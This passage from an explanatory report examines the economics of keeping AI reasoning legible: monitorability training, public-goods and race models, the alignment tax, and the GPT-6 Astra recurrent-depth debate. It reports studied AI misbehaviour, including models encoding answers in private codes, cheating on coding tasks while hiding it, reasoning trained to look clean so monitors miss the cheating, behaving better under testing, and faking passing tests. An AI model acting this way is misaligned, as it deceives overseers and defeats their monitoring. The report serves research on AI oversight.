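divided by the length of the answer. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.3 on average. The reward is then ln(0.8 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.98. If the probability is 0.3 whichever chain of thought comes first, the text tells a reader nothing about the answer, and the reward is zero.

A model could earn this reward by developing a private code in which harmless phrases stand for particular answers. Bakker and Anwar therefore penalize the model when the same chain of thought leads to different outputs than it did before training. The method uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to fool a particular one.

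In one experiment, researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available model from OpenAI, to keep its reasoning short. An extra training stage then recovered 56% of the monitorability lost on a set of hard science questions, while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. On competition maths, it recovered 24% and kept about 73%. The extra stage didn't reduce accuracy, and it raised accuracy on the maths problems from 59% to 64%. But the model had scored 78% on those problems before its reasoning was shortened, so shortening it wasn't worthwhile even without considering safety.

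Applying the stage to the original, uncompressed model left accuracy on the science questions roughly unchanged, at 50%, and slightly improved accuracy on the maths. But the average chain of thought on the science questions grew from 71 sentences to 81 under a cautious setting and 115 under a looser one. On a test of ethical judgement, a smaller model's reasoning roughly doubled in length. The developer pays for every token, so longer reasoning is a running expense, much like the one OpenAI found when it replaced a large model with a small one that thinks for longer.

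The penalty also matters for performance. The team took a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and hide it, and that solved only 11% of them honestly. With the full method, it solved 49%. Without the penalty, the average was 21%, results varied widely between runs, and the monitor raised many more false alarms. All these tests used deliberately constructed models, and Bakker and Anwar leave open whether the gains would extend to stronger agents that become hard to read during ordinary training.

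*Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried three other training methods, all of which generally improved monitorability. The paper also shows why the benefit to a developer is hard to measure. In tests that add a hint to a question, the model might have given the hinted answer even without the hint. Suppose it gives that answer 40% of the time without the hint and 80% with it, and the monitor flags half of the hinted answers. If the hint never steers the model away from the hinted answer, it caused half of those answers. The monitor might have flagged all of the answers the hint caused, or none of them.

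Fu and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower limit. For one small model on one task, training raised the score based on the upper limit by 12 points but reduced the one based on the lower limit by 6. The usual score uses the upper limit, so a developer looking only at that score would have thought the training was worth the money.

### Letting other people read the reasoning

A developer can keep a model readable without showing its reasoning to anyone, so none of the drawbacks described so far depend on disclosure. Showing the reasoning to outsiders adds the risk of distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the text. DeepSeek openly used output from its own R1 model to train much smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family, and a competitor could do the same with another developer's model without permission. If the developer hides the reasoning, a rival can still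 train on the answers but doesn't get the most instructive part of the output.

Showing customers the text is awkward too, because it may contain dangerous details, and training the model to make the text look safe can make it less truthful. Baker and colleagues suggest showing a summary written by a second model instead, but then the developer has to pay for that model, and the customer has to trust the summary.

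Giving approved evaluators access and publishing scores should be less of a burden. Davies and Bearman, who also want outside access, describe the four indicators they want developers to provide as "reasonably feasible to disclose." Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) might burden a company more. It calls for companies to share evidence on how monitorability varies with architecture and training method, and rivals could use that evidence to learn which designs are worth trying.

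On present evidence, the second premise is true but weaker than it sounds. Most of the costs that researchers have measured are modest, and the one that might be ruinous is only a guess.

| Type of cost | Best estimate | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Not training against a chain-of-thought monitor | An early gain in capability | Fair: Baker and colleagues' experiment on a less advanced model |
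| Running a smaller model for longer | Extra compute, or a small loss of capability at equal spending | Fair to weak: OpenAI trained each model once and ignored waiting time |
| Giving up recurrent depth | From nothing to a moderate amount, mostly in memory | Fair for small models, weak for frontier ones |
| Giving up latent reasoning altogether | Tenfold loss of efficiency at the time of AGI | Very weak: an informal poll with hugely varied answers |
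| Keeping the reasoning in one language | Slight loss of performance | Fair: DeepSeek's own report on one model |
| Training for monitorability | Little or no loss of accuracy; reasoning from 14% longer to about twice as long | Fair: Bakker and Anwar's controlled tests, none on a frontier model |
| Showing the reasoning to outsiders | Unknown; depends on who sees it and how much rivals learn | Very weak: the mechanism is clear but its commercial cost is not |

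## Why would competing firms supply too little legibility?

Keeping a model readable can be worth far more than it costs and still be a bad deal for the company that pays for it. In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson gave the standard rule for how much of a public good is enough. People should keep supplying more until the benefit of one more unit, added up over everyone who gets it, equals the cost of that unit. Everyone's benefit goes into the sum, because everyone can use the same unit:

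*MB*₁ + *MB*₂ + … + *MB*ₙ = *MC*.

Here *MB*₁ is the marginal benefit to the first person, meaning what one more unit is worth to them, and *MC* is the marginal cost of supplying that unit. A company that counts only its own benefit supplies less, stopping when its own *MB* equals *MC*.

Suppose a developer can add monitors to its training runs for 10 each. Each new monitor catches less than the one before, so the first is worth 15 to the developer, the second 11, the third 8, the fourth 5 and the fifth 2. Each is worth three times as much to everyone else combined. The developer buys two, because a third would cost 10 and bring it only 8. By Samuelson's condition it should have four, since the fourth is worth 20 to everyone together and the fifth only 8.

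Strictly, the rule applies to the lower risk of harm from a readable model, not to the model itself, but benefits to particular bystanders are added up the same way.

### Five firms

In an example with invented numbers, five developers each decide whether to keep a model readable. A readable model costs its developer 100 a year and yields benefits of 400. The developer gets 60 of this, from fewer bugs and incidents. Each of its four rivals gets 15, and the public gets the other 280, mostly as a lower chance of harm.

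Rivals learn from what the developer publishes, and they also have a stake in its safety record. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that unsafe products can bring burdensome regulation on a whole industry.

If only one developer keeps its model readable, it pays 100 and gets 60, so it loses 40. If all five do, each gets 60 from its own model and 15 from each of the other four, which totals 120 and leaves it 20 ahead after costs. But a developer that then stops saves 100 and gives up only 60. It still gets 60 from its rivals' efforts, so it ends up 60 ahead instead of 20.

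A company that stops making its model readable saves 100 and loses 60, however many rivals' models are readable, so a company that cares only about its own profit always stops. If all five reason this way, no model is readable. The companies together miss out on 100 a year, and the public misses out on 1,400.

If legibility cost less than 60, each developer would supply it for its own benefit. Between 60 and 120, no developer would supply it alone, but all five would gain from a joint agreement. Between 120 and 400, even a perfectly kept agreement would leave the developers worse off, though society as a whole would still gain. Above 400, legibility would cost more than it is worth to society, so firms that didn't supply it would not be underproviding it.

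At the original cost of 100, a subsidy of slightly more than 40 per firm would change each developer's decision. At a cost of 300, the subsidy would have to exceed 240, which is still less than the 280 the public would gain from each model.

### Losing customers to rivals

A developer may also lose business if readability makes its model slower or less capable. *To regulate or not* (2019) includes both kinds of loss in a simple mathematical model of a race between AI developers. Safe developers pay a cost that unsafe ones avoid, and they also advance more slowly.

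Suppose each readable firm also loses 50 in profit to its four rivals, who share it equally. A firm that is readable alone now loses 90 instead of 40, so the subsidy has to exceed 90. Without a subsidy, a firm would become readable only if doing so cost less than 10.

If all five firms provide legibility, each loses 50 to its rivals and gains 12.5 from each of the other four. These transfers cancel, so each firm is still 20 ahead. The firms can therefore still gain from a joint agreement at any cost up to 120. But a firm that breaks the agreement now ends up with 110, instead of the 60 it would have had without competition for customers.

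| Rivals with readable models | Gain if readable, no profit shift | Gain if unreadable, no profit shift | Gain if readable, with profit shift | Gain if unreadable, with profit shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −40 | 0 | −90 | 0 |
| Three | 5 | 45 | −7.5 | 82.5 |
| Four | 20 | 60 | 20 | 110 |

The row for three rivals shows the result for the members when four firms join an agreement and a fifth refuses. Without the profit shift, the members still come out 5 ahead. With it, each loses 7.5, because some of their customers go to the outsider and none come back. The transfers cancel only if every serious competitor takes part and customers don't respond to less capable models by using AI less.

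Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies resist rules that fix in advance when they must act, because such rules expose tradeoffs and limit managers' discretion. Companies may also resist making models' reasoning readable for a similar reason, since a record of what a model was doing makes it harder for them to claim that they had no warning.

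Some experimental evidence suggests that people cut corners because they fear falling behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up risk for the player who chose it, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Unsafe choices came partly from early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as from a taste for risk. This supports the idea that competition matters, but the participants were playing a game and had no board, customers or regulator to answer to, so the result doesn't show how much competition matters to a real company.

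### Weakest links and best shots

In the five-firm example, each readable model adds the same benefit whatever the other firms do. Some public goods instead depend on the smallest contribution. If each family on a low-lying island builds the sea wall along its own stretch of coast, water comes in at the lowest point and floods everyone. The economist Jack Hirshleifer used an example like this in 1983 and called this kind of good a weakest-link good.

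Legibility would be a weakest-link good if a single unreadable model could cause a disaster that affected everyone. In that case, with the same numbers but no profit shift, one unreadable model would wipe out the whole benefit. When all five models are readable, each firm still gets 120 and pays 100. A firm that stopped making its model readable would save 100 but lose 120, so the arrangement is stable without a subsidy or punishment.

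Firms could still find it difficult to reach that outcome. The first firm to make its model readable pays 100 and gets nothing until all the others have done the same, so it is also stable for no firm to start. The firms lack confidence in one another. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute distinguishes coordination problems like this, in which individual and collective interests mostly align, from competitive races, in which they diverge. Cooperation is generally easier when the interests align.

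The profit shift turns the first kind of problem into the second. A firm that stops being readable while all the others remain so now takes 12.5 in profit from each of them. It still loses the 120 and saves the 100, but it ends up with 50 instead of the 20 it would get by staying readable, so universal readability is no longer stable. It would be stable if the firm that stopped gained less than 20 in total from the others, or if it gained 50 and firms received a subsidy of slightly more than 30 for staying readable.

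Actual legibility probably falls between the two cases. Better monitoring at OpenAI could have protected Hugging Face in July 2026 whatever other developers were doing, and a company that uses its model's reasoning to find bugs keeps that benefit even if its rivals' models are opaque. The weakest-link case better fits a catastrophe that any one advanced system could cause alone.

Nobody knows how many unreadable models it would take to cause a catastrophe, and this uncertainty can discourage cooperation. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which investment collapsed when participants didn't know the threshold for catastrophe, even among people who understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate.

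Published methods for reading models are closer to what economists call a best-shot good, where the single best effort determines what everyone gets. Suppose a method costs 100 to develop and publish, and the benefits divide up as before. Once one firm has done the work, a second firm that repeats it wastes 100. A firm that develops the method alone still loses 40, so the method may never appear, but now one subsidy is enough instead of five. The rivals could also share the cost. If each contributed 12, each would come out 3 ahead, and the developer, paying the remaining 52, would come out 8 ahead.

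A company that valued the method at more than 100 would pay for it alone. But if there are several such companies, each may delay paying to see whether another will.

### What happens in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety developers would choose when racing to build the first very powerful AI. Underprovision has a different cause in this model, where teams take risks only because they are competing. The model includes no harm to bystanders, and a disaster is as bad for the team that causes it as for every other team.

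Each of *n* teams has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

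In the simplest version, no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1 in *n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x*/*μ*. Winning when it would otherwise have lost is worth *s* × *e*. But if it was going to win anyway, it has added *x* to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

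*s* × *e*/*μ* = 1/*n*, or *s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*),

with *s* never going above 1. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, which makes it 80%. Halving the enmity between the five teams brings it down to 60%.

The danger disappears if *μ* is large enough, meaning that differences in skill matter much more than anything a team can gain by skimping on safety. With five teams and an enmity of 1, all of them choose full safety once *μ* reaches 5. If we treat *s* as the effort a developer puts into legibility, the modest losses from legibility that researchers have measured so far correspond to a large *μ*, and a tenfold gain from latent reasoning would correspond to a small one. A race therefore leads developers to give up readable models only if doing so gives them a real advantage.

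Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information can make the race more dangerous. For two teams with *e* at 1 and *μ* at 2, their formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows anything about skill. If each team knows only its own skill, the chance is 33%, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate. If both know everyone's skill, it is 42%, because the leader cuts safety when it sees a rival close behind. This information is about how good the teams are, not what their AI systems are computing, so the result is a reason to be careful with disclosures that also tell competitors how close they are, rather than an argument against legibility. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust one another.

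Askell and colleagues doubt that real AI development will be like this race, which has a finish line and in which only the winner's AI matters. They consider a definite endpoint speculative and think companies might instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead. They also acknowledge that coming second can have advantages, because a follower can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If coming first brings little advantage, companies have less reason to cut back on safety.

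*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the more basic assumption that racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. It argues that people may overestimate the rewards of racing, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. In the five-firm example, this means a developer's own benefit from caution is greater than 60, and perhaps greater than the cost of 100. That could be true of a developer that expects to suffer badly from its own mistakes, though probably not for the largest disasters, where its losses are capped.

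### When competing firms would supply enough

Many industries reward speed without racing to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues give the example of drug companies, which gain from getting to market quickly but don't generally sell untested drugs. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make these companies pay for more of the harm they cause. If a company is certain to be first, they expect it to invest in safety as far as these pressures reward it. A leader far ahead of its nearest competitor also has less reason to trade safety for speed.

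Companies without such a lead might still cooperate. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make this easier. Everyone gains a lot from cooperating, a firm loses little if it cooperates and the others don't, a firm gains little by letting the others down, everyone suffers when nobody cooperates, and the companies trust one another. In the five-firm example, each firm gains 20 from cooperating, a lone provider loses 40, and a firm that lets the others down gains 40. The profit shift raises the lone provider's loss and the gain from letting the others down to 90 each, but leaves the gain from cooperating at 20.

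Trust alone doesn't help in the basic example, because a firm that is sure its rivals will cooperate still earns more by stopping. It can help if the firms face the same choice every year. Suppose each firm keeps its model readable only as long as all the others do. A firm that stops gets 60 in the first year and nothing afterwards, while a firm that carries on gets 20 every year. If a dollar of profit next year is worth *d* dollars today, carrying on is worth 20/(1 − *d*), which is at least 60 when *d* is two-thirds or more. With the profit shift, stopping brings in 110, so *d* must be at least 0.82.

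An established company would normally value next year's profit at more than 82 cents on the dollar. It might not if it thought one firm could win the race permanently within a year or two. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that very rapid progress would make development more like a game played once. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, lists the usual conditions for cooperation through repetition (patient players, endless repetition and perfectly observable actions) and argues that AI development doesn't meet them.

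The third condition is a particular problem for legibility. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show how much can depend on firms seeing what their rivals do. In their model, two firms each advance their technology until they decide to stop for good. The further the leader goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the firms are level, each wants to continue as long as a little more progress would raise its profits by a greater percentage than the chance of disaster it would add.

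If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both will have stopped by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will do the same. Competition for market share delays this point. With the settings from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, it comes after about 1.0 units of time if the firms always split the market evenly, and after about 3.5 if a technical lead wins market share.

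When each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, one possible outcome is that neither ever stops and disaster is certain. The same can happen when each firm suspects that its rival will never stop, whatever the firm itself does. Faster news doesn't always help, because at middling levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself.

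Fudenberg and Koh write about firms that stop advancing, rather than firms that keep their models readable. A company can hide a loss of readability more easily than it can hide continued development, because outsiders who can't see the raw chain of thought may not notice the loss for some time. If an agreement relies on each company responding to the others' lapses, the companies would then respond late.

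Customers could make readability profitable even if companies didn't cooperate. If a readable model attracted business, profit would shift to the firm that made it instead of to its rivals. A firm that gained 50 from its rivals this way would come out 10 ahead even if no other firm provided readability, and any gain above 40 would leave it ahead.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, examines how customers' demand can lead an AI provider to invest in safety. In his set-up, one provider rents a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers, but not the provider's. The provider still invests in safety because the agencies will pay a higher fee for a safer model.

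The provider first decides how much safety training to do and negotiates a fee with each business. The businesses then add their own safety training and compete for customers. More training always reduces accidents, but each addition helps less than the last.

Competition between the businesses generally makes them invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from the others, which is good for that business but not for the industry as a whole. Tsoy's formulas use a measure of how similar the businesses' products are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With five businesses and a similarity of 0.5, each values a reduction in its own costs about 2.3 times as much as the industry as a whole would. (Competition can also work the other way, since it lowers profits and leaves less to gain from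 investing.)

The provider may invest too little in safety training, because the training helps every business at once but the provider gets only the share of the gain it can bargain for. If it charges a subscription and gets half the gain, it weighs half the benefit against the full cost. Suppose also that the effective value of its safety data grows with the square root of the amount. Then, as long as the businesses are still adding training of their own, the provider uses about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The businesses would together be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates separately.

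Tsoy's result makes the sceptic's view of legibility more plausible for everyday failures, such as a chatbot's bad advice. But he leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that more safety training never makes a model less useful, whereas readability may reduce performance. The businesses in his set-up also bear the losses from accidents themselves, so they have a reason to pay for prevention. A customer has much less reason to pay for readability that mainly protects other people.

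Customers also have to be able to tell which models are safer. Askell and colleagues think most can't, partly because it is so hard to explain what a neural network is doing. Waiting to see which models cause accidents is a poor way to learn about catastrophic or irreversible failures.

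## How does this argument differ from the alignment tax?

The argument about legibility resembles an older one about alignment. Paul Christiano, who once ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, told Filan (2021) in an interview that an AI system is aligned if it is trying to do what you want. The alignment tax is what developers give up by building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. In a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, markovial and Dakara warn that the word "tax" can mislead, because developers may give up time, computing power or performance as well as money. They expect the tax to fall somewhere between two extremes. At zero, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. At the other extreme, aligning a system destroys everything useful about it, so people have to choose between unaligned AI and no AI.

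The idea of an alignment tax goes back at least to 2017, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that alignment adds significant development time. The EA Forum's entry *alignment tax* credits Christiano with distinguishing two responses. One is to get developers to pay the tax, by persuading them individually or helping them coordinate, and the other is to reduce it, by favouring algorithms that are easy to align or making existing algorithms easier to align.

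Competition makes it hard for a company to accept the alignment tax. If two companies have equally capable models and one loses some performance by aligning its model, customers who care about that performance can switch to the other. The company that aligned its model then loses market share, and unaligned systems spread even if nobody prefers them for being unaligned.

### Three kinds of tax

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's safety team at the time, divided the tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax is a loss of capability compared with the unaligned model. A development tax is the money and effort spent on alignment, such as researchers' time and payments to people who rate the model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before an aligned version is ready to release.

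Leike suggests measuring the performance tax by the extra compute an aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If the aligned model has to write two answers to every question and submit the better one, it uses twice the compute, so the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, it uses 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 times the compute, a tax of 30%. (Leike's post gives 40%, which a reader corrected.) OpenAI measures the extra compute that monitorability requires in much the same way.

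Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for companies that sell access to models, because their customers can switch easily. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, whose safety restrictions got in the way of some legitimate uses. Rivals with fewer restrictions became more widely used, though he acknowledges that they differed in other ways too. The alignment tax argument doesn't depend on competition, since a monopolist would also lose sales by offering a less capable model.

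The other two taxes, development cost and delay, are easier for companies to share. Leike roughly guesses that aligning InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built from. The process took about nine months the first time, but by late 2022 OpenAI could do it in three by reusing data and code. A company that publishes its methods can save its rivals some of this work, but each rival still bears any loss of performance in its own model.

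A developer can also accept a much higher tax on systems it doesn't sell. Suppose using AI systems to do the alignment research for a new model would cost 1% of the model's development budget without a tax. Leike calculates that a 1,000% tax would raise the cost to only 11%. The same reasoning suggests that a company could afford to keep its internal research models unusually readable, provided the resulting delay didn't matter much.

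### What researchers have measured

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported one of the first measured alignment taxes. InstructGPT, made by training GPT-3 on people's ratings of its answers, scored lower than GPT-3 on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text recovered most of the loss. The resulting model beat GPT-3 on one of the tests but still trailed it on others. The final training runs for the largest version used less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a low tax because a high one would encourage people to use more capable but unaligned models.

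Later results on reasoning models were less encouraging. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that training models to reason made them less safe, and that safety training afterwards restored their safety but reduced their accuracy on reasoning tests. Of the two sets of safety data it compared, the one that restored more safety also reduced accuracy more. One model's accuracy fell by only about 1%, but its safety improved less than the other models' did.

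*Safety Tax* described the trade-off as seemingly unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Other methods have since reduced it, though *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that they leave a slight loss. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to a model's initial training data rather than relying only on later training, and reports a marginal effect on general capabilities. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the evidence, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a trade-off.

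### When the safer model performs better

The alignment tax can be negative, meaning that the aligned system performs better. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) gave Anthropic's language models a long prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made small models worse but improved the two largest, which had 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On a language test called Lambada, it slightly lowered the scores of models of all sizes. The team cautioned that more intensive alignment work might still reduce performance.

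Some definitions would miss a negative tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's general score before safety training minus its score after, so a model that goes from 70 to 73 has a tax of −3. *SAVeR²* (2026) counts only losses, so it would record the same improvement as a tax of zero.

*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that a significant tax looks increasingly unlikely. It cites a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, about 65% of whom disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. The survey measures what researchers believe and provides little evidence about the size of the tax.

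InstructGPT is the most striking example of a negative alignment tax, because people preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But the training had mostly taught the model to do what its user asked, which is the part of alignment that customers pay for. Ouyang and colleagues admit that the model usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Leike adds that the preference figures leave out content restrictions, which can make a model less useful by blocking legitimate requests. A negative tax is therefore more likely where alignment helps the buyer than where it protects other people from the buyer.

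Legibility can have a negative tax too, since a model that reasons in readable text does better on hard problems than one that answers immediately. But a company choosing its next design compares readable reasoning with the best unreadable alternative. If somebody invents a much more efficient form of latent reasoning, the tax on legibility becomes positive even though the readable model is as good as before.

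### What customers notice

In both arguments, the developer bears a burden and others get most of the benefit. The terms are also related, since Baker and colleagues cited the InstructGPT paper when they introduced the phrase "monitorability tax." Christiano's two responses to the alignment tax apply to legibility as well. Governments or companies can find ways to pay for readable models, and researchers can reduce the burden of making models readable.

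Developers get some commercial reward for alignment that they don't get for legibility, but only for preventing faults that customers can detect. A programmer whose coding assistant deletes the wrong files, or fakes a passing test result for code that later fails, can complain or buy from another company. But a customer who gets a right answer from an unreadable model has no reason to wonder whether the reasoning behind it was informative, and often can't see the raw reasoning anyway.

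Alignment also works without anybody watching, whereas legibility has to pass through a reader. A simple way to estimate the value of reading a model is to multiply four things together:

chance of a serious fault × chance a reader spots it × chance someone then acts in time × harm prevented.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a fault that would do 1,000 of damage. Someone reading the model would spot the fault 80% of the time, and the company would act in time on half of those warnings. Reading the model is then worth 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 40. If the company ignores every warning, reading the model is worth nothing. Training that halves the chance of the fault is worth 50 even if nobody reads the model. OpenAI's response to the June 2026 alarm showed that inaction is a real risk.

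After that training, reading the model is worth only 20, because there are fewer problems left to catch. A developer that trusts its alignment work therefore has a defensible reason to spend less on legibility. But the developer may be wrong about how well its alignment worked, and reading the model is one way to find out.

### Telling whether a model is aligned

Legibility helps people check claims about alignment, so a shortage of legibility can cause a shortage of alignment. The economist George Akerlof described the mechanism in 1970, using the market for second-hand cars. Suppose buyers would pay 100 for an aligned model and 60 for an unaligned one, and alignment costs the developer 20. If buyers can tell which is which, alignment raises the price by 40, so the developer pays for it. If they can't, both kinds of model sell for the same price, and a developer that skips alignment saves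 20. Buyers who expect this will offer only 60, and the aligned model disappears from the market even though they would have paid 100 for it.

Agreements between companies have a similar weakness, because cheating pays more the longer it goes unnoticed. In the basic five-firm example, where the others respond after a year, cooperation lasts if each firm values next year's dollar at 67 cents or more. If an agreement to align models had the same profits at stake but cheating took two years to notice, the figure would rise to 82 cents, and if the firms never noticed, cheating would always pay.

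Buyers and rivals have other evidence, including how a model behaves in tests, but a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Its reasoning can reveal this, but unless outsiders can access that reasoning, neither the market nor the agreement would change much.

### When better behaviour makes a model harder to read

Alignment and legibility can also compete directly. When Baker and colleagues penalized a model for bad-looking reasoning, it cheated less overall, but their monitor caught almost none of the remaining cheating. GPT-6 Astra may be a commercial example, since people have called it better aligned but harder to monitor.

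Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how much of the remaining misbehaviour goes undetected. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of its tasks and a monitor catches 90% of those cases, so 1% of tasks contain uncaught misbehaviour. Training reduces the misbehaviour to 4% of tasks, but the monitor now catches only 10% of it, so the uncaught share rises to 3.6%. The overseers are worse off even though the model's measured behaviour is much better. To keep the uncaught share from rising, the monitor would have to catch at least 75% of the misbehaviour that remains after training.

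If nobody reads the reasoning, the training is purely an improvement, from 10% to 4%. So a developer that doesn't monitor its models has less reason to avoid this kind of training, and using it may make monitoring less useful to anyone who tries it later.

### Is legibility just part of the alignment tax?

One could argue that the alignment tax already covers legibility, so legibility needs no separate argument. Leike defines an alignment tax as any additional cost incurred in aligning a system, and developers read their models partly to find and correct misalignment. The researchers' work and the computing power used by monitors would then be development taxes, and giving up a more efficient but unreadable design would be a performance tax. This is a sensible way for a company to account for work on its own model, and it avoids counting the same monitor as both alignment and legibility.

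Treating legibility as part of the alignment tax makes it harder to see when a company lowers the tax by making its model less legible. A company that trains its model's reasoning to look good could report a low or even negative alignment tax, because the model behaves better and solves more problems. That figure would not show the loss of legibility, which somebody would have to measure separately.

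Treating legibility as an alignment tax also hides who benefits from it. An evaluator or a government may want to read a model that its developer considers fully aligned, because they don't want to rely on the developer's opinion. Even if they find nothing wrong and the developer changes nothing, what they learn helps them decide whether to allow the model into a hospital or a power grid.

Either tax can also change without the other. If researchers made alignment free, developers would have no financial reason to deploy unaligned models, but they could still choose an opaque architecture because it was cheaper to run. A subsidy for better-behaved models would not discourage that choice. If the subsidy depended only on measured behaviour, it could even reward a developer for training that makes its model harder to read.

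## Did competition reduce legibility in the case of GPT-6 Astra?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it described the model as harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also uses recurrent depth, a looping design that lets a model do more computation between written tokens. Critics saw this as the first sign of companies racing to give up readable models, but OpenAI attributed the difficulty in monitoring to other causes.

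### The leak and OpenAI's replies

The public first learned of the design a few days before the release, when the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in part of the model. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) explains that the method can make a model much cheaper to run, at a time when many businesses were complaining about the price of the most advanced models.

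Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was right, OpenAI appeared to have crossed one of the AI industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the design "potentially reckless." He pointed out that investigators had needed the agents' chains of thought to work out what happened at Hugging Face.

"Red line" overstates what companies had agreed to. A 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability, but a company could do that and still choose to reduce it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of the paper's many co-authors.

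Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They feared that OpenAI would make looping normal, and that other companies would copy it and take it further until nobody could follow their models' reasoning. Safety researchers, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, also argued that Astra was doing less of its reasoning in visible text. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) notes that people arguing about the model had co-written the 2025 warning.

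Pachocki replied on social media that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought and had worked to preserve it since its first reasoning model. He and several colleagues said the company had limited the looping so that Astra's reasoning would stay legible. He expected monitoring to become harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes."

According to Understanding AI, Pachocki also wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Depth means how many operations a model performs one after another before it writes each token. If GPT-4 had 100 layers (an invented figure), Astra could pass information through at most 200 layers per token. Over 1,000 tokens of written reasoning, it could pass information through up to 200,000 layers in sequence, so looping on this scale can't replace written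 reasoning on problems that need a long sequence of steps.

The number is less reassuring about the change from one model to the next. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and Astra replaced GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol had only half of GPT-4's depth, Astra could be four times as deep as Sol and Pachocki's statement would still be true. A better-trained network can also get more done with the same number of layers.

Pachocki (2026) set out his views in *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September. He recalls realising in 2023 that people would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves within their lifetimes. He now expects AI progress to continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive their own development. He promises that OpenAI will withhold further scaling on its own if it has to, but believes that broader interventions are also needed. On the legibility of chains of thought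 (CoT), he writes that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

In a commentary that shares the essay's title, *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets Pachocki's quick replies as an attempt to prevent a race to the bottom on monitorability. If rivals believed that OpenAI had pulled ahead by giving up readable reasoning, they would have a reason to do the same, even if the belief was false. A denial can therefore help prevent a race, but it also serves OpenAI's interests, so the measurements deserve more weight than the assurances.

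### What the tests found

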